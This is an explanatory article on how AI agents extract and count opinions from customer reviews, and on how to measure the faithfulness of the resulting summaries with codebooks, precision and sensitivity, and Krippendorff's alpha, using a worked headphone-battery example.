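# Measuring faithfulness when AI agents extract and summarise user opinions

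## How agents turn reviews into summaries, and what can go wrong

A review summary is a short text that tells readers what many customers have written about a product. Since 2023, large online shops have used large language models to write these summaries. These models are programs trained on large amounts of text that can classify and write text when instructed. People call a system an AI agent when a model does this kind of task in several steps, each using the results of the one before. Public bodies use similar systems to summarise responses to consultations.

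AI-written summaries of user reviews are becoming more common. *Reddit Reviews want to turn user discussions into easily digestible product reviews* (Oberoi, 2026) reports that Reddit began in November 2026 to turn its users' conversations into reviews of about 10,000 products, with AI-written summaries and links to the original discussions. *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping* (Axios, 2026) describes a shopping assistant that places AI-written summaries on Amazon's search and product pages. Few shoppers will read thousands of reviews to check a summary, so they rely on its faithfulness, the degree to which it reports what people wrote in the source texts, including how many wrote it.

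### From 10,000 reviews to one paragraph

Suppose a shop has 10,000 reviews of one model of headphones, and 500 of them (5%) say the battery failed within a year. An agent that summarises these reviews has to select which ones to use, extract the opinions in them, decide which reviews express each claim, count those reviews, and write the summary. A claim is a statement that a review may or may not express, such as "the battery failed within a year".

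Real systems merge or reorder some of these steps. *End-to-End Aspect-Guided Review Summarization at Scale* (Boytsov, DeGenova and colleagues, 2025) describes the live system at Wayfair, an online furniture shop, in enough detail to follow a review from start to finish.

Selection determines whose opinions can reach the summary. Wayfair's system extracts opinions from every review, then passes a sample of at most 200 reviews per product to the model that writes the text, weighting the sample by how often each opinion occurs. An agent that instead drew 200 of the headphone reviews at random would get about 10 battery complaints on average. In roughly nineteen draws out of twenty it would get between 4 and 16, so by chance the complaint could appear in anywhere from 2% to 8% of the sampled reviews. Unlike random sampling, a biased selection consistently favours some opinions over others. Rijo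 (2026), in *Google AI writes positive-only review summaries into Search ads in 4 markets*, reports that Google writes review summaries into search advertisements from positive reviews only, and shows them when it predicts that they will improve the advertisement's performance. Under that rule, most of the 500 battery complaints would drop out at the start, and later steps could not recover them.

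Extraction turns free text into a list. Wayfair submits each review separately to a language model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, with instructions to return up to five aspects of the product and a sentiment for each (positive, mixed or negative). From a review that calls a sofa stylish but complains of firm cushions and cheap fabric, the model extracts a positive opinion of the look and negative opinions of the cushions and fabric. Opinions can get lost in this step. A headphone review that covers the sound, fit, case, price and microphone before mentioning the dead battery has six aspects, so a list of five must leave one out. The average review in Wayfair's published dataset is only 124 characters long, so the limit probably matters little there. It would matter more for long submissions to a public consultation.

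Customers word the same complaint in hundreds of ways, and the agent must decide which wordings make the same claim. Wayfair's model maps rarer terms onto broader ones, so that "shipping speed" and "packaging condition" both become "delivery". This reduced the number of distinct aspects from 178,054 to 19,014. The agent needs some merging to count claims, but merging can also misclassify them. For example, a "battery" category would include both a customer whose headphones died after eight months and one who gets only six hours from a charge. If the summary then reported the whole category as battery failures, it would attribute to the second customer a complaint they never made.

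The counting step is more likely to go wrong in the choice of denominator than in the addition, which rarely fails. If 2,000 of the 10,000 headphone reviews mention the battery, the 500 complaints come from 5% of all reviewers and 25% of those who mention it. Both figures are correct, but a reader who mistakes the second for the first will think the fault is five times as common as the reviews suggest.

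Finally, the model writes the summary. Wayfair's summaries are about 300 to 500 characters long, which leaves little room for numbers. Without numbers, it is easy to exaggerate how common an opinion is, because "Customers report that the battery fails" could describe 50 reviews or 5,000. Before launch, trained evaluators compared 341 of Wayfair's summaries with the reviews behind them, looking for overstated or understated sentiment, misdescribed aspects and omitted aspects. Boytsov and colleagues report that the evaluators found no error in 285 of the summaries, or 84%. This is a good result, but the evaluation mainly tested whether each aspect appeared with the right sentiment, and none of the error categories deals specifically with how many customers held an opinion. The evaluators also sometimes disagreed. Three people judged a tenth of the sample, and at least two of them agreed in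 70% of cases. Most of the disagreements were over whether an error was major or minor.

### Amazon's "Customers say"

The most familiar AI-generated review summary is probably the "Customers say" paragraph on Amazon's product pages. Wang and Wang, in *Does AI-Generated Review Summarization Affect Consumer Purchasing Behavior?*, date its introduction to August 2023. In its launch statement, Amazon described a short paragraph highlighting the product features and customer sentiment that written reviews frequently mention. At first, only some mobile shoppers in the United States saw it. Amazon said that the feature uses only reviews from verified purchases, and that 125 million customers had contributed nearly 1.5 billion reviews and ratings to its stores in the previous year.

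According to a later account by Amazon, the summary draws only on the content of customer reviews, updates automatically as new ones arrive, and appears directly above the reviews on the page. Shoppers can click on an aspect of the product, such as "speed", to see how many times customers have mentioned it, the positive and negative sentiment about it, and direct quotations. Amazon reports that the summaries receive hundreds of millions of impressions a week.

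The paragraph itself is much vaguer about quantity. *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) reproduces one for a camera. It begins "Customers praise the camera's picture quality" and describes the autofocus, reliability, battery life and menus in the same way. It gives a number only once, for a single customer who noted that the camera has plenty of features for both stills and video, and otherwise refers to "customers" or "they". Shoppers can click to see mention counts, which supply some of the missing detail. But the number of mentions may not equal the number of customers, since one review can bring up the battery three times. Amazon's descriptions of the feature also give no error rate for the counts, so a shopper who sees that an aspect has 300 mentions cannot tell how many of them the system misread.

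### Content analysis

Social scientists faced the problem of reporting fairly on a mass of text long before language models existed. Their method, content analysis, sorts texts into categories by written rules so that researchers can count the results and others can repeat the sorting. It developed through the study of mass media. *Milestones in the History of Content Analysis* (Neuendorf, 2002) describes how Edgar Dale of Ohio State University sorted descriptions of 1,500 films into ten types, such as love, crime and comedy, for a large research project on how films affected children. Dale published his work in 1935. Soon afterwards, the political scientist Harold Lasswell began using counts to study propaganda. *Lasswell's Propaganda Concept Goes to Court* (Rantanen) traces his quantitative method to American court cases of 1939 to 1941, for which the government wanted evidence that certain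 publications were foreign propaganda. For one of these cases, Lasswell's team marked material as favourable (plus), unfavourable (minus) or neutral (zero) and counted the marks. *Content Analysis Introduction* (Franzosi) quotes Lasswell and two colleagues, who said in 1952 that there was no reason to use content analysis unless the question was quantitative. Summarising reviews raises such questions, for example how many reviewers say the battery failed.

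When a count helps to convict somebody, the defence can object that another reader would have counted differently, and the defendants' lawyers did criticise Lasswell's results. Content analysis meets this objection by treating coding as measurement and testing how large the coder's error is. The coder is the person or model that decides which category or claim applies to each text. Dale checked his film categories on 300 films and reported average agreement of 87%, and Lasswell worked out procedures for pilot tests and for training coders. Researchers now start from a codebook, the written rules, with definitions and examples, that coders follow. *Generative Large Language Models (gLLMs) in Content Analysis* (Kravets-Meinke, Schmid-Petri and colleagues, 2025) explains that researchers test and revise the codebook over several rounds until people can apply it consistently. Reliability is the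 degree to which different coders, or one coder at different times, give the same labels. One way to express it is Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement corrected for chance. Validity is the degree to which the labels capture what the researchers set out to measure, and it needs separate attention because two coders can agree perfectly and both be wrong. To test a language model, researchers usually compare its decisions with reference labels, which are decisions they treat as correct, in most cases because people made them with care. These tests don't remove the error, but they let researchers estimate its size, publish it beside the result and sometimes correct for it.

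### What a good coder does to the headphone reviews

Suppose a language model labels each of the 10,000 headphone reviews by whether it claims the battery failed within a year, and each review also has a reference label. Each review then falls into one of four cells, depending on its model label and its reference label.

| | Review expresses the claim | Review does not express it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
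| Coder marks the claim as present | 450 (true positives) | 475 (false positives) | 925 |
| Coder marks the claim as absent | 50 (false negatives) | 9,025 (true negatives) | 9,075 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity, which many papers call recall, is the proportion the coder marks correctly among reviews that express the claim. Here it is 450 of 500, or 0.90. Specificity is the same proportion among reviews that do not express the claim, here 9,025 of 9,500, or 0.95. The coder adds 475 false complaints to the 450 true ones it finds, even though most people would call it a good coder.

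This is because the 5% error rate applies to the 9,500 customers who never said that their battery failed, and they outnumber those who did by nineteen to one. Precision, the proportion of reviews marked as expressing the claim that do express it, is therefore 450 of 925, or 0.49. A shopper who clicked through to the reviews behind the complaint would find that more than half of them don't make it. A summary that took its figure straight from the coder would put the complaint at 9.25% of reviews, when the true share is 5%.

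Researchers often combine precision and sensitivity into a single F1 score, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × (precision × sensitivity) / (precision + sensitivity)

The headphone coder's F1 is 0.63. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a coder with high sensitivity but poor precision still gets a low F1. Plain accuracy, the proportion of all decisions that are correct, can be high even when precision is poor. The coder classifies 9,475 of the 10,000 reviews correctly, or 94.75%. A program that marked every review as free of battery complaints would find none of the complaints but still score slightly higher, at 95%.

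Precision and F1 also depend on how common the claim is in the reviews. If 5,000 of the 10,000 reviews expressed the claim, a coder with the same sensitivity and specificity would find 4,500 of them and wrongly flag only 250 others. Its precision would rise to 0.95 and its F1 score to 0.92. An F1 score from a test set in which half the texts express the claim is therefore a poor guide to how the same coder will do on a complaint that one customer in twenty makes. Sensitivity and specificity change less from one set of reviews to another, provided that the new reviews are about as hard to code as those in the test.

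These figures describe the coder's labels, but a shopper sees only the paragraph that a model writes from them. A model can write a misleading paragraph even from perfect counts, so the accuracy of the labels and the fairness of the summary are separate questions. Errors may also change what readers do. In an experiment by Wang and colleagues with 278 people, opinions of a product tended to move in the direction of the summary.

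## What it means for a review to express a claim

A workable definition is that a review expresses a claim if its author presents the claim as true, in whatever words, so that anyone who believes the review must also believe the claim. Without a definition, people judging which of the 10,000 headphone reviews express the claim that the battery failed within a year will not all pick the same 500.

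A review does not express a claim if it only mentions the claim's topic, as in "I chose these for the battery", or only shares its sentiment. "The battery is a joke" is as negative as a report that the battery failed, but the reviewer may just mean that the headphones need charging every day.

Implication is harder to judge. Coders can test for it by adding a sentence that denies the claim and checking whether the review still makes sense. If it does, the review only hints at the claim. For example, "I'm on my second pair since March" may make a reader suspect that the battery failed, but the reviewer could add "I left the first pair on a train" without contradicting anything. "Bought in January, and by August they only switched on while charging" does express the claim, even without the words "battery" or "failed", because it would make no sense beside "the battery still works".

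### Eight difficult reviews

The definition still leaves some cases open to dispute, and these need specific rules. In the table, "other" means the review reports a battery problem that the claim doesn't cover. Such a review counts as "no" in the share of reviews that express the claim.

| Difficulty | Review | Decision | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negated complaint | "Two years of daily use and the battery still hasn't failed." | No | Code what the reviewer asserts, whatever words appear. |
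| Sarcasm | "Brilliant battery. Lasted four whole months before it died for good." | Yes | Use the meaning that the reviewer evidently intends. |
| Hearsay | "Mine are new, but my sister's battery died after six months." | Other | Count only the reviewer's own pair. |
| Conditional | "If the battery dies within a year, I'm sending them back." | No | A feared or imagined failure is not a report of one. |
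| Failure after 13 months | "Battery died at 13 months, just out of warranty." | Other | Apply the time limit as written. |
| Older version | "The battery in my old Mark 1 died in five months, so I bought the Mark 2." | Other | Count only the version under review. |
| Mixed verdict | "Gorgeous sound, and worth it even though the battery went after ten months. Four stars." | Yes | Ignore the overall rating. |
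| No object | "Died on me after seven months." | Unclear | Do not guess what died unless the rest of the review shows it. |

Some of these rules could reasonably have been different. A shopper might want to know that the sister's battery failed, but she may have written her own review, and counting both would turn one failure into two. The 13-month rule is harder to defend, since a battery that lasts 13 months is hardly better than one that lasts 12, but two coders will apply it in the same way. If many batteries fail just after the warranty ends, the summary needs a second claim with a longer limit, because counting those failures under the first would make its wording false.

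### Choosing the unit

A coder also needs to know the unit, which is how much text each decision covers. It could be a whole review, a sentence or a single mention. In *A Human-Centered Workflow for Using Large Language Models in Content Analysis*, Zupic (2026) asks researchers to choose the unit when they design the study, before they write any prompts.

Choosing whether to count reviews or sentences can change the reported figure severalfold. Suppose the 10,000 reviews average five sentences each, and the 500 customers with failed batteries write 800 sentences about them. The complaint then appears in 5% of reviews but only 1.6% of sentences. Most readers of a summary want to know how many customers had the problem, so it is better to count reviews.

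The whole review is often the better unit for coding too, because a sentence coded on its own loses its context. In "I bought these in January. The battery was great at first. Dead by August," you can't tell from any single sentence that the battery failed within a year.

Many systems nevertheless code sentences and then count a review if at least one of its sentences matches. Under this rule, people who write longer reviews are more likely to have a complaint wrongly attributed to them. Suppose a coder wrongly flags 1% of sentences that do not express the claim. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag in a five-sentence review is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%, which is almost the error rate that produced 475 false complaints in the headphone example. In a fifteen-sentence review, the chance is about 14%.

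Shortening the text to avoid this problem can remove claims. *Quantitative Argument Summarization and Beyond* (Bar-Haim, Kantor and colleagues, 2020) analysed comments that residents of Austin, Texas, had written for their mayor, using only the first sentence of each. About half of the comments had just one sentence, but if a resident opened with a compliment and raised a problem in a later sentence, the analysis missed the problem.

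### A full codebook entry

A codebook entry puts the definition, the rules and the unit in one place. For the battery claim it might read as follows.

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Title | The reviewer's own battery failed within 12 months |
| Unit | The whole review, including its title. Make one decision per review. |
| Definition | The reviewer presents it as true that the battery in their own pair of this model stopped working, or lost so much capacity that they could no longer use the headphones normally, no more than 12 months after purchase. |
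| Include | Any wording with this meaning, such as "won't hold a charge" or "only works plugged in". Include sarcastic reports, failures that the seller later put right, and reviews with high ratings. |
| Exclude | Batteries that were weak from the start. Fears, predictions and conditionals. Other people's headphones, and other models or versions. Failures after more than 12 months. Faults in the cable or charging case. |
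| Borderline: yes | "Nine months old and it now lasts twenty minutes." "Battery gave out after about a year." (Treat "a year" and "about a year" as 12 months.) |
| Borderline: unclear | "Battery died. Avoid." (No time given.) "Died on me after seven months." (No object given.) |
| Options | Yes. No. Other: the review reports a battery problem outside the definition; name the problem. Unclear: the review may express the claim, but the text does not settle it; say what is missing. |

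"Other" and "unclear" decisions indicate different problems. If many reviews were coded "other" and all of them mentioned the charging case, that would show that the codebook lacks a claim about it. Frequent "unclear" decisions show that reviewers leave out something the definition needs, here usually the date of the failure. Facts outside the review could settle some of the unclear cases. For example, if the headphones went on sale eight months ago, every failure happened within a year. The codebook should state whether coders may use such facts.

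Detailed rules can greatly improve agreement between coders. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, took coding tasks from 14 political science studies, coded 100 texts for each task themselves, and gave 13 language models the same codebooks. One task was to decide whether documents from Cold War crises dealt mainly with an adversary's politics or with military matters. Agreement among the three human coders, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was only about 0.27. They then rewrote the codebook with clearer definitions, explicit rules for inclusion and exclusion, and guidance on mixed cases, and coded the same texts again. Agreement rose to 0.64, though some of the gain may have come from practice, since they had seen the texts before. Several recent models' agreement with the human coders also rose, to between 0.54 and 0.64, but two small,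 older models did worse with the longer instructions.

### Rewriting the codebook for a model

Human coders learn a codebook partly by talking about it, whereas a model has only the written text. Kravets-Meinke and colleagues advise against simply pasting the codebook into a prompt. They recommend a prompt that gives the model a role, the text to code, the task and definitions, and an exact format for the answer. Small changes in wording, even from "classify" to "classification", can alter the results.

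*Scalable Qualitative Coding with LLMs* (Dunivin, 2024) describes this rewriting in detail. The codebook had nine codes for how newspaper passages portrayed the scholar and activist W. E. B. Du Bois. One code, "Academic Repute", marked passages in which academics spoke about him. People understood it, but GPT-4 kept applying it to passages about his own standing as an academic. Rewriting the definition did not fix this, but renaming the code "Out of the Mouth of Academics" did, even with the original definition. Dunivin also found that GPT-4 was more likely to follow an instruction near the start of a definition, that it followed "do" instructions more readily than "do not" instructions, and that the words "explicit" and "implicit" helped to control how much it inferred beyond what a passage stated.

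A code's title matters because models may rely on it more than on the definition beneath it. *When LLMs Fall Short in Deductive Coding* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports the same tendency in newer models. A code called "battery failure" could therefore lead a model to include every customer who gets only six hours from a charge. This is why the entry above uses the full claim as its title.

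Some rules are conventions that no model could guess. In *Navigating the Prompt Space*, Gunes, Florczak and Yildirim (2026) had models sort the titles of US Congress bills into 21 policy topics. The official codebook places abortion under civil rights, but the models often chose health until the researchers added a note about this to the prompt. The rule that "about a year" means 12 months is also a convention of this kind.

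Zupic recommends that the prompt also require a verbatim quotation to support each decision and specify what to return when the text lacks the information. A quotation lets a person check a "yes" in seconds, and a program can confirm that the quoted words occur in the review.

Anyone revising the prompt needs reference labels to test each version against. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) describes an experiment by He and colleagues in which 20 people repeatedly revised their prompts without reference labels. After four or more rounds, only nine of them had improved the accuracy of the labels their prompts produced.

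### One prompt per claim, and asking for reasons

An agent that checks 20 claims can put them all in one prompt or ask about each separately. It can also ask the model for reasons before an answer. Dunivin tested both choices with GPT-4 on 111 passages and measured agreement with human labels using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance much as alpha does.

| Average kappa across nine codes | Without reasons | With reasons |
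|---|---|---|
| Whole codebook in one prompt | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| One prompt per code | 0.59 | 0.68 |

When prompts asked for reasons, using a separate prompt for each code raised kappa from 0.60 to 0.68. Asking for reasons raised it from 0.59 to 0.68 when each code had its own prompt. These gains were large for the time, but the test was small. One code applied to only nine passages, so a few decisions could change its score a lot. Dunivin had also refined the definitions using prompts that asked for reasons, which may have favoured that format.

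Later work gives less support to asking for reasons. Nakamura and colleagues tested all 64 combinations of six optional prompt parts on seven open models. Explicit classification rules raised agreement with the human labels by about 3 percentage points, the most of any part. An instruction to reason step by step added about 0.6 points. That may understate the benefit of reasoning, because a full prompt they published tells the model to think step by step but output only "Yes" or "No", leaving no room to write out the reasoning. *Scaling Qualitative Analysis with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that adding step-by-step reasoning to a prompt without refined instructions lowered kappa from 0.43 to 0.36. Zupic points out that many newer models already reason internally before they answer, so telling them to is less necessary and sometimes harmful. Reasons still help the codebook's writer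 see which phrase the model misread.

The evidence on separate prompts is also mixed. Li and colleagues tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on medical students' conversations with a simulated patient. When the models answered a yes-or-no question about each of 12 codes, agreement was much lower than when they chose one code from the full list, with kappa below 0.20 for most of the rare codes. The two tests used different samples, so the comparison is imperfect. But the codes were also similar, such as "routine background question" and "logically organized diagnostic question". The models tended to apply broader or related codes too freely, and a model given one code at a time cannot check whether another fits better.

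Unlike those conversations, a review can express many claims, so separate questions make more sense for reviews. *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026) also notes that agreement is generally high for yes-or-no schemes and varies widely for codebooks of 10 to 30 codes. A sensible compromise is to ask about one claim at a time but name the most similar claims in the exclusion rules, as the battery entry does with weak batteries and faulty charging cases. This requires many questions, since 20 claims and 10,000 reviews make 200,000.

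Putting several reviews into each prompt would reduce that number, but researchers disagree about whether it harms accuracy. Kravets-Meinke and colleagues recommend one text at a time, because neighbouring texts can influence a decision and models may handle those in the middle of a batch less well. Gunes and colleagues tried batches of 1 to 1,000 bill titles with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and in more than half of their prompt designs some larger batch size was more accurate than one title per prompt. Bill titles are much shorter than most reviews, so this result may not carry over. They also found that most of the improvement came from adding a little context, and that adding more sometimes reduced accuracy. All these tests of prompt format used models much weaker than the best of late 2026, so anyone building an agent now would have to repeat them on their own reviews.

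### Key Point Analysis

So far the claims have come from a person, but Key Point Analysis, a method from IBM Research, finds them in the reviews and then counts them. It first selects short, well-formed sentences as candidate "key points". A trained model scores how well each of the other sentences matches each candidate, and a sentence is assigned to its best match if the score passes a threshold. The program then ranks the candidates by their number of matches, removes near-duplicates and reassigns their sentences. For one hotel with 2,662 reviews, the output included "Rooms had a foul odor", which was matched to 3.1% of the reviews.

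When Bar-Haim and colleagues applied the 2020 version to product and hotel reviews, its most common error was matching a sentence to a key point of opposite polarity, such as praise to a complaint. They had trained the matching model on debate arguments, in pairs that always took the same side, so it had never learned that the side mattered. "The only bad thing is it's battery life" matched 90% of the comments on one iPod's battery, but that figure is hard to trust because the model could count praise as a complaint.

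Bar-Haim, Eden and colleagues (2021), in *Every Bite Is an Experience*, added a sentiment classifier so that positive and negative sentences could match only key points of the same polarity. Polarity errors became rare, and the most common error was then to match a sentence to a key point that made the same claim about a different target. For example, a complaint about refilling wine and soda counted towards "Coffee was never even refilled". The review of the older headphones could lead to the same error.

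They tested the new version on Yelp reviews. With the threshold set so that 80% of reviews matched at least one key point, precision was 0.77 for hotels and 0.83 for restaurants, so roughly one match in five was wrong. This was by a strict standard, where a match counted as correct only if at least 85% of the annotators accepted it. Precision improved when people edited the list of key points by hand, which took about an hour for each type of business. The 80% figure is the share of reviews with at least one match, not the method's sensitivity. A hotel review that praises the view and complains about the smell counts as covered even if only the praise is matched, so the test doesn't measure how many complaints the method missed.

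In their 2020 paper, Bar-Haim and colleagues argued that low precision can be tolerable when matching comments to key points. If 10% of comments match a key point and half of the matches are wrong, 5% of comments still make the point, so it is still important. This reasoning works for deciding which points belong in a summary, but not for a summary that reports the 10% figure, because half of those comments don't make the point.

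Language models can now replace the trained matching model. Wayfair's system takes a similar approach, but it counts aspects with a sentiment attached rather than full claims. A language model can also apply a codebook entry directly. The older matching model compared one sentence with another, so it could not apply a rule such as "count only the version under review".

### When a text has no single correct code

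The people who judged IBM's matches often disagreed with one another. In the 2020 study, chance-corrected agreement between individual annotators was only 0.38. It rose to 0.63 between the majority decisions of two separate seven-person panels.

Better rules would probably have reduced this disagreement, but arguably no rules could remove it. Nakamura and colleagues cite the content analyst Klaus Krippendorff for the view that texts have no "reader-independent" qualities. Readers bring the meaning, so two careful people can interpret a text differently without either making a mistake. On this view, measuring accuracy against a single set of reference labels counts other defensible readings as errors.

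Their own results support part of this. They asked political scientists who specialised in the subjects of two of the studies to code 20 texts each. Where the 13 language models mostly agreed with one another, the specialists agreed 93% of the time. Where the models were most divided, even the specialists agreed only 60% of the time, not far above the 50% expected by chance.

How much readers agree on whether a review expresses a claim depends on the claim. Across the 14 studies, agreement among the three human coders (alpha) ranged from 0.87 for negative campaigning to −0.02 for emotive rhetoric. "The battery failed within a year" is a factual claim about a specific period, so it is usually clear whether a review makes it. "The council does not listen to people like us", which might come up in a public consultation, requires much more interpretation.

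A rule can still make a decision reproducible when other readings are possible. Anyone who applies the battery entry to the 13-month review will choose "other", including people who think the limit should have been 18 months. They can see the rule, disagree with it and recount with their own limit. But making a count more reproducible can make it less accurate. A program that counted every review containing both "battery" and "died" would give the same answer each time, but it would include the sister's headphones and miss the pair that only switched on while charging.

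For reviews that stay ambiguous under good rules, Nakamura and colleagues propose reporting a range. The lower bound treats every unclear review as a "no", and the upper bound treats every one as a "yes":

lower bound = clear yes / all reviews

upper bound = (clear yes + unclear) / all reviews

If 500 of the 10,000 headphone reviews clearly express the claim and another 120 are unclear, the share lies between 5% and 6.2%, provided that the coders got the clear cases right. One proposed way to find the unclear reviews without reading all 10,000 is to run several models, treat disagreement between them as a sign of ambiguity, and correct the result with a random sample that people have checked. The range becomes too wide to be useful when many reviews are ambiguous, and too narrow when coders overlook ambiguity. A codebook with no "unclear" option hides the ambiguity. If coders marked the 120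 unclear reviews "no", the summary would report 5%, and readers would not know that the figure could be as high as 6.2%.

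## Krippendorff's alpha and what agreement shows

The simplest way to compare two coders is to count how often they give the same label, but this raw agreement can be high even when one of them has done no work. Suppose two people code 200 headphone reviews for the claim that the battery failed within a year. One reads every review and finds 10 complaints. The other marks all 200 "no" without reading any. They agree on 190 reviews, or 95%.

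Coders agree on some reviews by chance, and on most reviews if nearly every label is "no". Chance agreement also depends on the number of categories. Edgar Dale's 87% agreement on ten types of film was better than 87% on an evenly split yes-or-no question would have been, because people choosing at random among ten types would seldom match. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, add that the bottom of the percent agreement scale has no useful meaning. Two coders score 0% only if they disagree about every text, which is very unlikely when they work independently. A reader therefore can't tell how much better than worthless 80% agreement is.

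### Observed and expected disagreement

Krippendorff's alpha compares the coders' disagreement with the disagreement that chance would produce:

alpha = 1 − Do / De

Do is the observed disagreement, the proportion of paired labels that differ. De is the expected disagreement, the proportion that would differ if the labels had nothing to do with the reviews. Alpha is 1 when coders never disagree, 0 when they disagree as often as chance predicts, and negative when they disagree more often than that.

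For two coders and a yes-or-no code, the formula needs four counts:

- n is the total number of labels, which is twice the number of reviews.
- n1 is the number of "yes" labels from both coders together.
- n0 is the number of "no" labels from both coders together.
- o01 is the number of reviews on which one coder said "yes" and the other "no".

To find De, imagine putting all n labels in a bag and drawing two at random. The probability of drawing a "no" and then a "yes" is (n0 / n) × (n1 / (n − 1)), and the reverse order is equally likely. The observed disagreement is o01 divided by the number of reviews, n / 2. So:

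De = 2·n0·n1 / (n(n − 1))

Do = 2·o01 / n

alpha = 1 − (n − 1)·o01 / (n0·n1)

Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff’s Alpha-Reliability*, gives an example in which Meg and Owen label ten items 0 or 1 and disagree on four of them. Their 20 labels include 14 zeros and 6 ones, so alpha is 1 − (19 × 4) / (14 × 6), or 0.095. They agree on 60% of the items, but they would be expected to agree on about 56% by chance.

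### Two claims with 95% agreement

Suppose two careful coders check the same 200 headphone reviews for the claims that the battery failed within a year and that the sound is good. They disagree about 10 reviews for each claim.

| | Battery failed within a year | Sound is good |
|---|---|---|
| Both coders say yes | 6 | 95 |
| Both coders say no | 184 | 95 |
| Coders disagree (o01) | 10 | 10 |
| Raw agreement | 95% | 95% |
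| "Yes" labels (n1) | 22 | 200 |
| "No" labels (n0) | 378 | 200 |
| Disagreements expected by chance | 21 | 100 |
| Alpha | 0.52 | 0.90 |

The last row comes from the formula, with n = 400:

battery: 1 − (399 × 10) / (378 × 22) = 0.52

sound: 1 − (399 × 10) / (200 × 200) = 0.90

The coders disagreed a tenth as often as chance predicts on the sound claim, and about half as often as chance predicts on the battery claim. They agreed on only six of the 16 reviews that at least one of them marked as battery failures. Their agreement on the other 184 reviews is little evidence of whether they can recognise a complaint.

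Coders can therefore disagree about far fewer reviews when a complaint is rare. To reach an alpha of 0.80 with each claim's number of "yes" labels unchanged, they could disagree about only four of the 200 reviews for the battery claim, but about 20 for the sound claim.

### Is this a flaw in alpha?

*Liberal-Conservative Hierachies of Reliability Estimators* (2024) reports that since 2013 a growing number of authors have complained about "paradoxes and abnormalities" in chance-corrected coefficients, especially Krippendorff's alpha and Cohen's kappa. The best-known example is a low coefficient despite high raw agreement.

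The critics can point out that a coder doesn't become less skilful when a claim becomes rarer. The headphone coder, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, has an alpha of about 0.60 with the reference labels when 5% of reviews express the claim, but would have an alpha of 0.85 if half of them did. Critics also doubt that drawing labels from a bag is a realistic picture of chance, since trained coders don't guess that way when unsure.

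Defenders reply that alpha measures the labels, and that the labels for a rare claim are less trustworthy. This coder's precision is 0.95 for the common claim but 0.49 for the rare one. A sample with few complaints also provides little evidence of how well anyone recognises them. If both coders marked all 200 reviews "no", they would agree 100% of the time, but the expected disagreement would be zero and alpha would be undefined.

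For review summaries, the defenders have the better argument, because readers care about the complaints, not the thousands of reviews without them. But readers can't tell from an alpha of 0.52 whether the codebook is poor or the claim is just rare, so researchers should publish the counts in the table alongside alpha.

### Kappa, AC1 and F1

Other coefficients treat the same labels differently. The last column below covers the earlier pair of coders, in which one found 10 complaints and the other read nothing.

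| | Battery failed | Sound is good | One coder reads nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.52 | 0.90 | −0.02 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.52 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| F1 score | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0 |

Cohen's kappa calculates chance agreement from each coder's own proportion of "yes" labels, whereas alpha pools them. Hayes and Krippendorff object that kappa can therefore rise when one coder says "yes" more often than the other. If each coder said "yes" in five of the ten battery disagreements, kappa is 0.519. If the same coder said "yes" in all ten, kappa rises to 0.525, even though that coder would report the complaint in 8% of reviews and the other in 3%. Alpha is 0.520 in both cases, so it doesn't show the discrepancy either.

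The statistician Kilem Gwet devised AC1, which attributes less agreement to chance when labels are lopsided. This avoids the paradox, but it also gives a score of 0.95 to a pair of coders in which one missed every complaint.

The F1 score leaves out the reviews that both coders mark "no", so it also shows poor agreement on rare claims. But it does not correct for chance, and a program that marked every review "yes" would score 0.67 on a claim that half the reviews express.

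### Larger teams and more complicated labels

Most coefficients work only for two coders who label everything. Alpha also works for larger teams, because it compares every pair of labels within a review. If three coders label a review "yes", "yes" and "no", one of the three pairs matches. Alpha gives each pair less weight as the number of coders grows, so a review with three labels counts as only three labels.

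The same method handles missing labels. Krippendorff gives an example with four coders and 12 items, in which 7 of the 48 labels are missing. One item has only one label, so the calculation leaves it out because there is no other label to compare it with. The other 40 labels give an alpha of 0.743. Alpha can still be misleading if coders skip the reviews they find hard, since the remaining ones are easier to agree on. An "unclear" option like the one in the battery codebook keeps those reviews in the calculation.

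When categories have an order, such as negative, mixed and positive, confusing negative with positive is a worse error than confusing negative with mixed. Alpha accounts for this by multiplying each disagreement by the square of the distance between the two labels. In an example from Hayes and Krippendorff, five people rated 40 newspaper articles on whether they portrayed an election challenger as a sure loser, somewhat competitive, competitive or a likely winner. Alpha was 0.48 when every disagreement counted equally, but 0.76 when the calculation included the order, because most disagreements were between neighbouring ratings.

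The battery entry's options (yes, no, other and unclear) have no such order. If the summary will report only the share of reviews marked "yes", it makes sense to merge the other three before calculating alpha, because a disagreement between "no" and "other" doesn't affect that share.

A review can also express several claims. The simplest solution is to treat each claim as a separate question and calculate an alpha for each. Krippendorff also gives a version of alpha that compares whole sets of labels, in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, a guide for users of a text-coding program. If one coder labels a passage with battery and sound and the other labels it with battery and price, two of their four labels have no match, so the coders partly disagree. A single alpha for all claims is convenient, but good agreement on 19 easy claims can hide poor agreement on the twentieth. Kravets-Meinke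 and colleagues advise repeating the whole validation procedure for each variable.

### How high should alpha be?

Krippendorff wrote in the 2004 edition of his textbook that "it is customary to require α ≥ .800", as quoted in Statistics How To's *Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability Estimate*. Where tentative conclusions are acceptable, he called 0.667 "the lowest conceivable limit". An alpha of 0.800 means that coders disagree a fifth as often as expected by chance, and 0.667 means a third as often.

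Krippendorff originally justified the threshold of about 0.8 by observing, in the 1980 edition, that correlations between coded variables tend to be statistically insignificant when agreement falls below it, because coding errors obscure them. Hayes and Krippendorff also reject the common test of whether agreement is significantly better than chance, since data can pass it easily and still contain too many errors to use. The relevant measure is how far agreement falls short of perfect.

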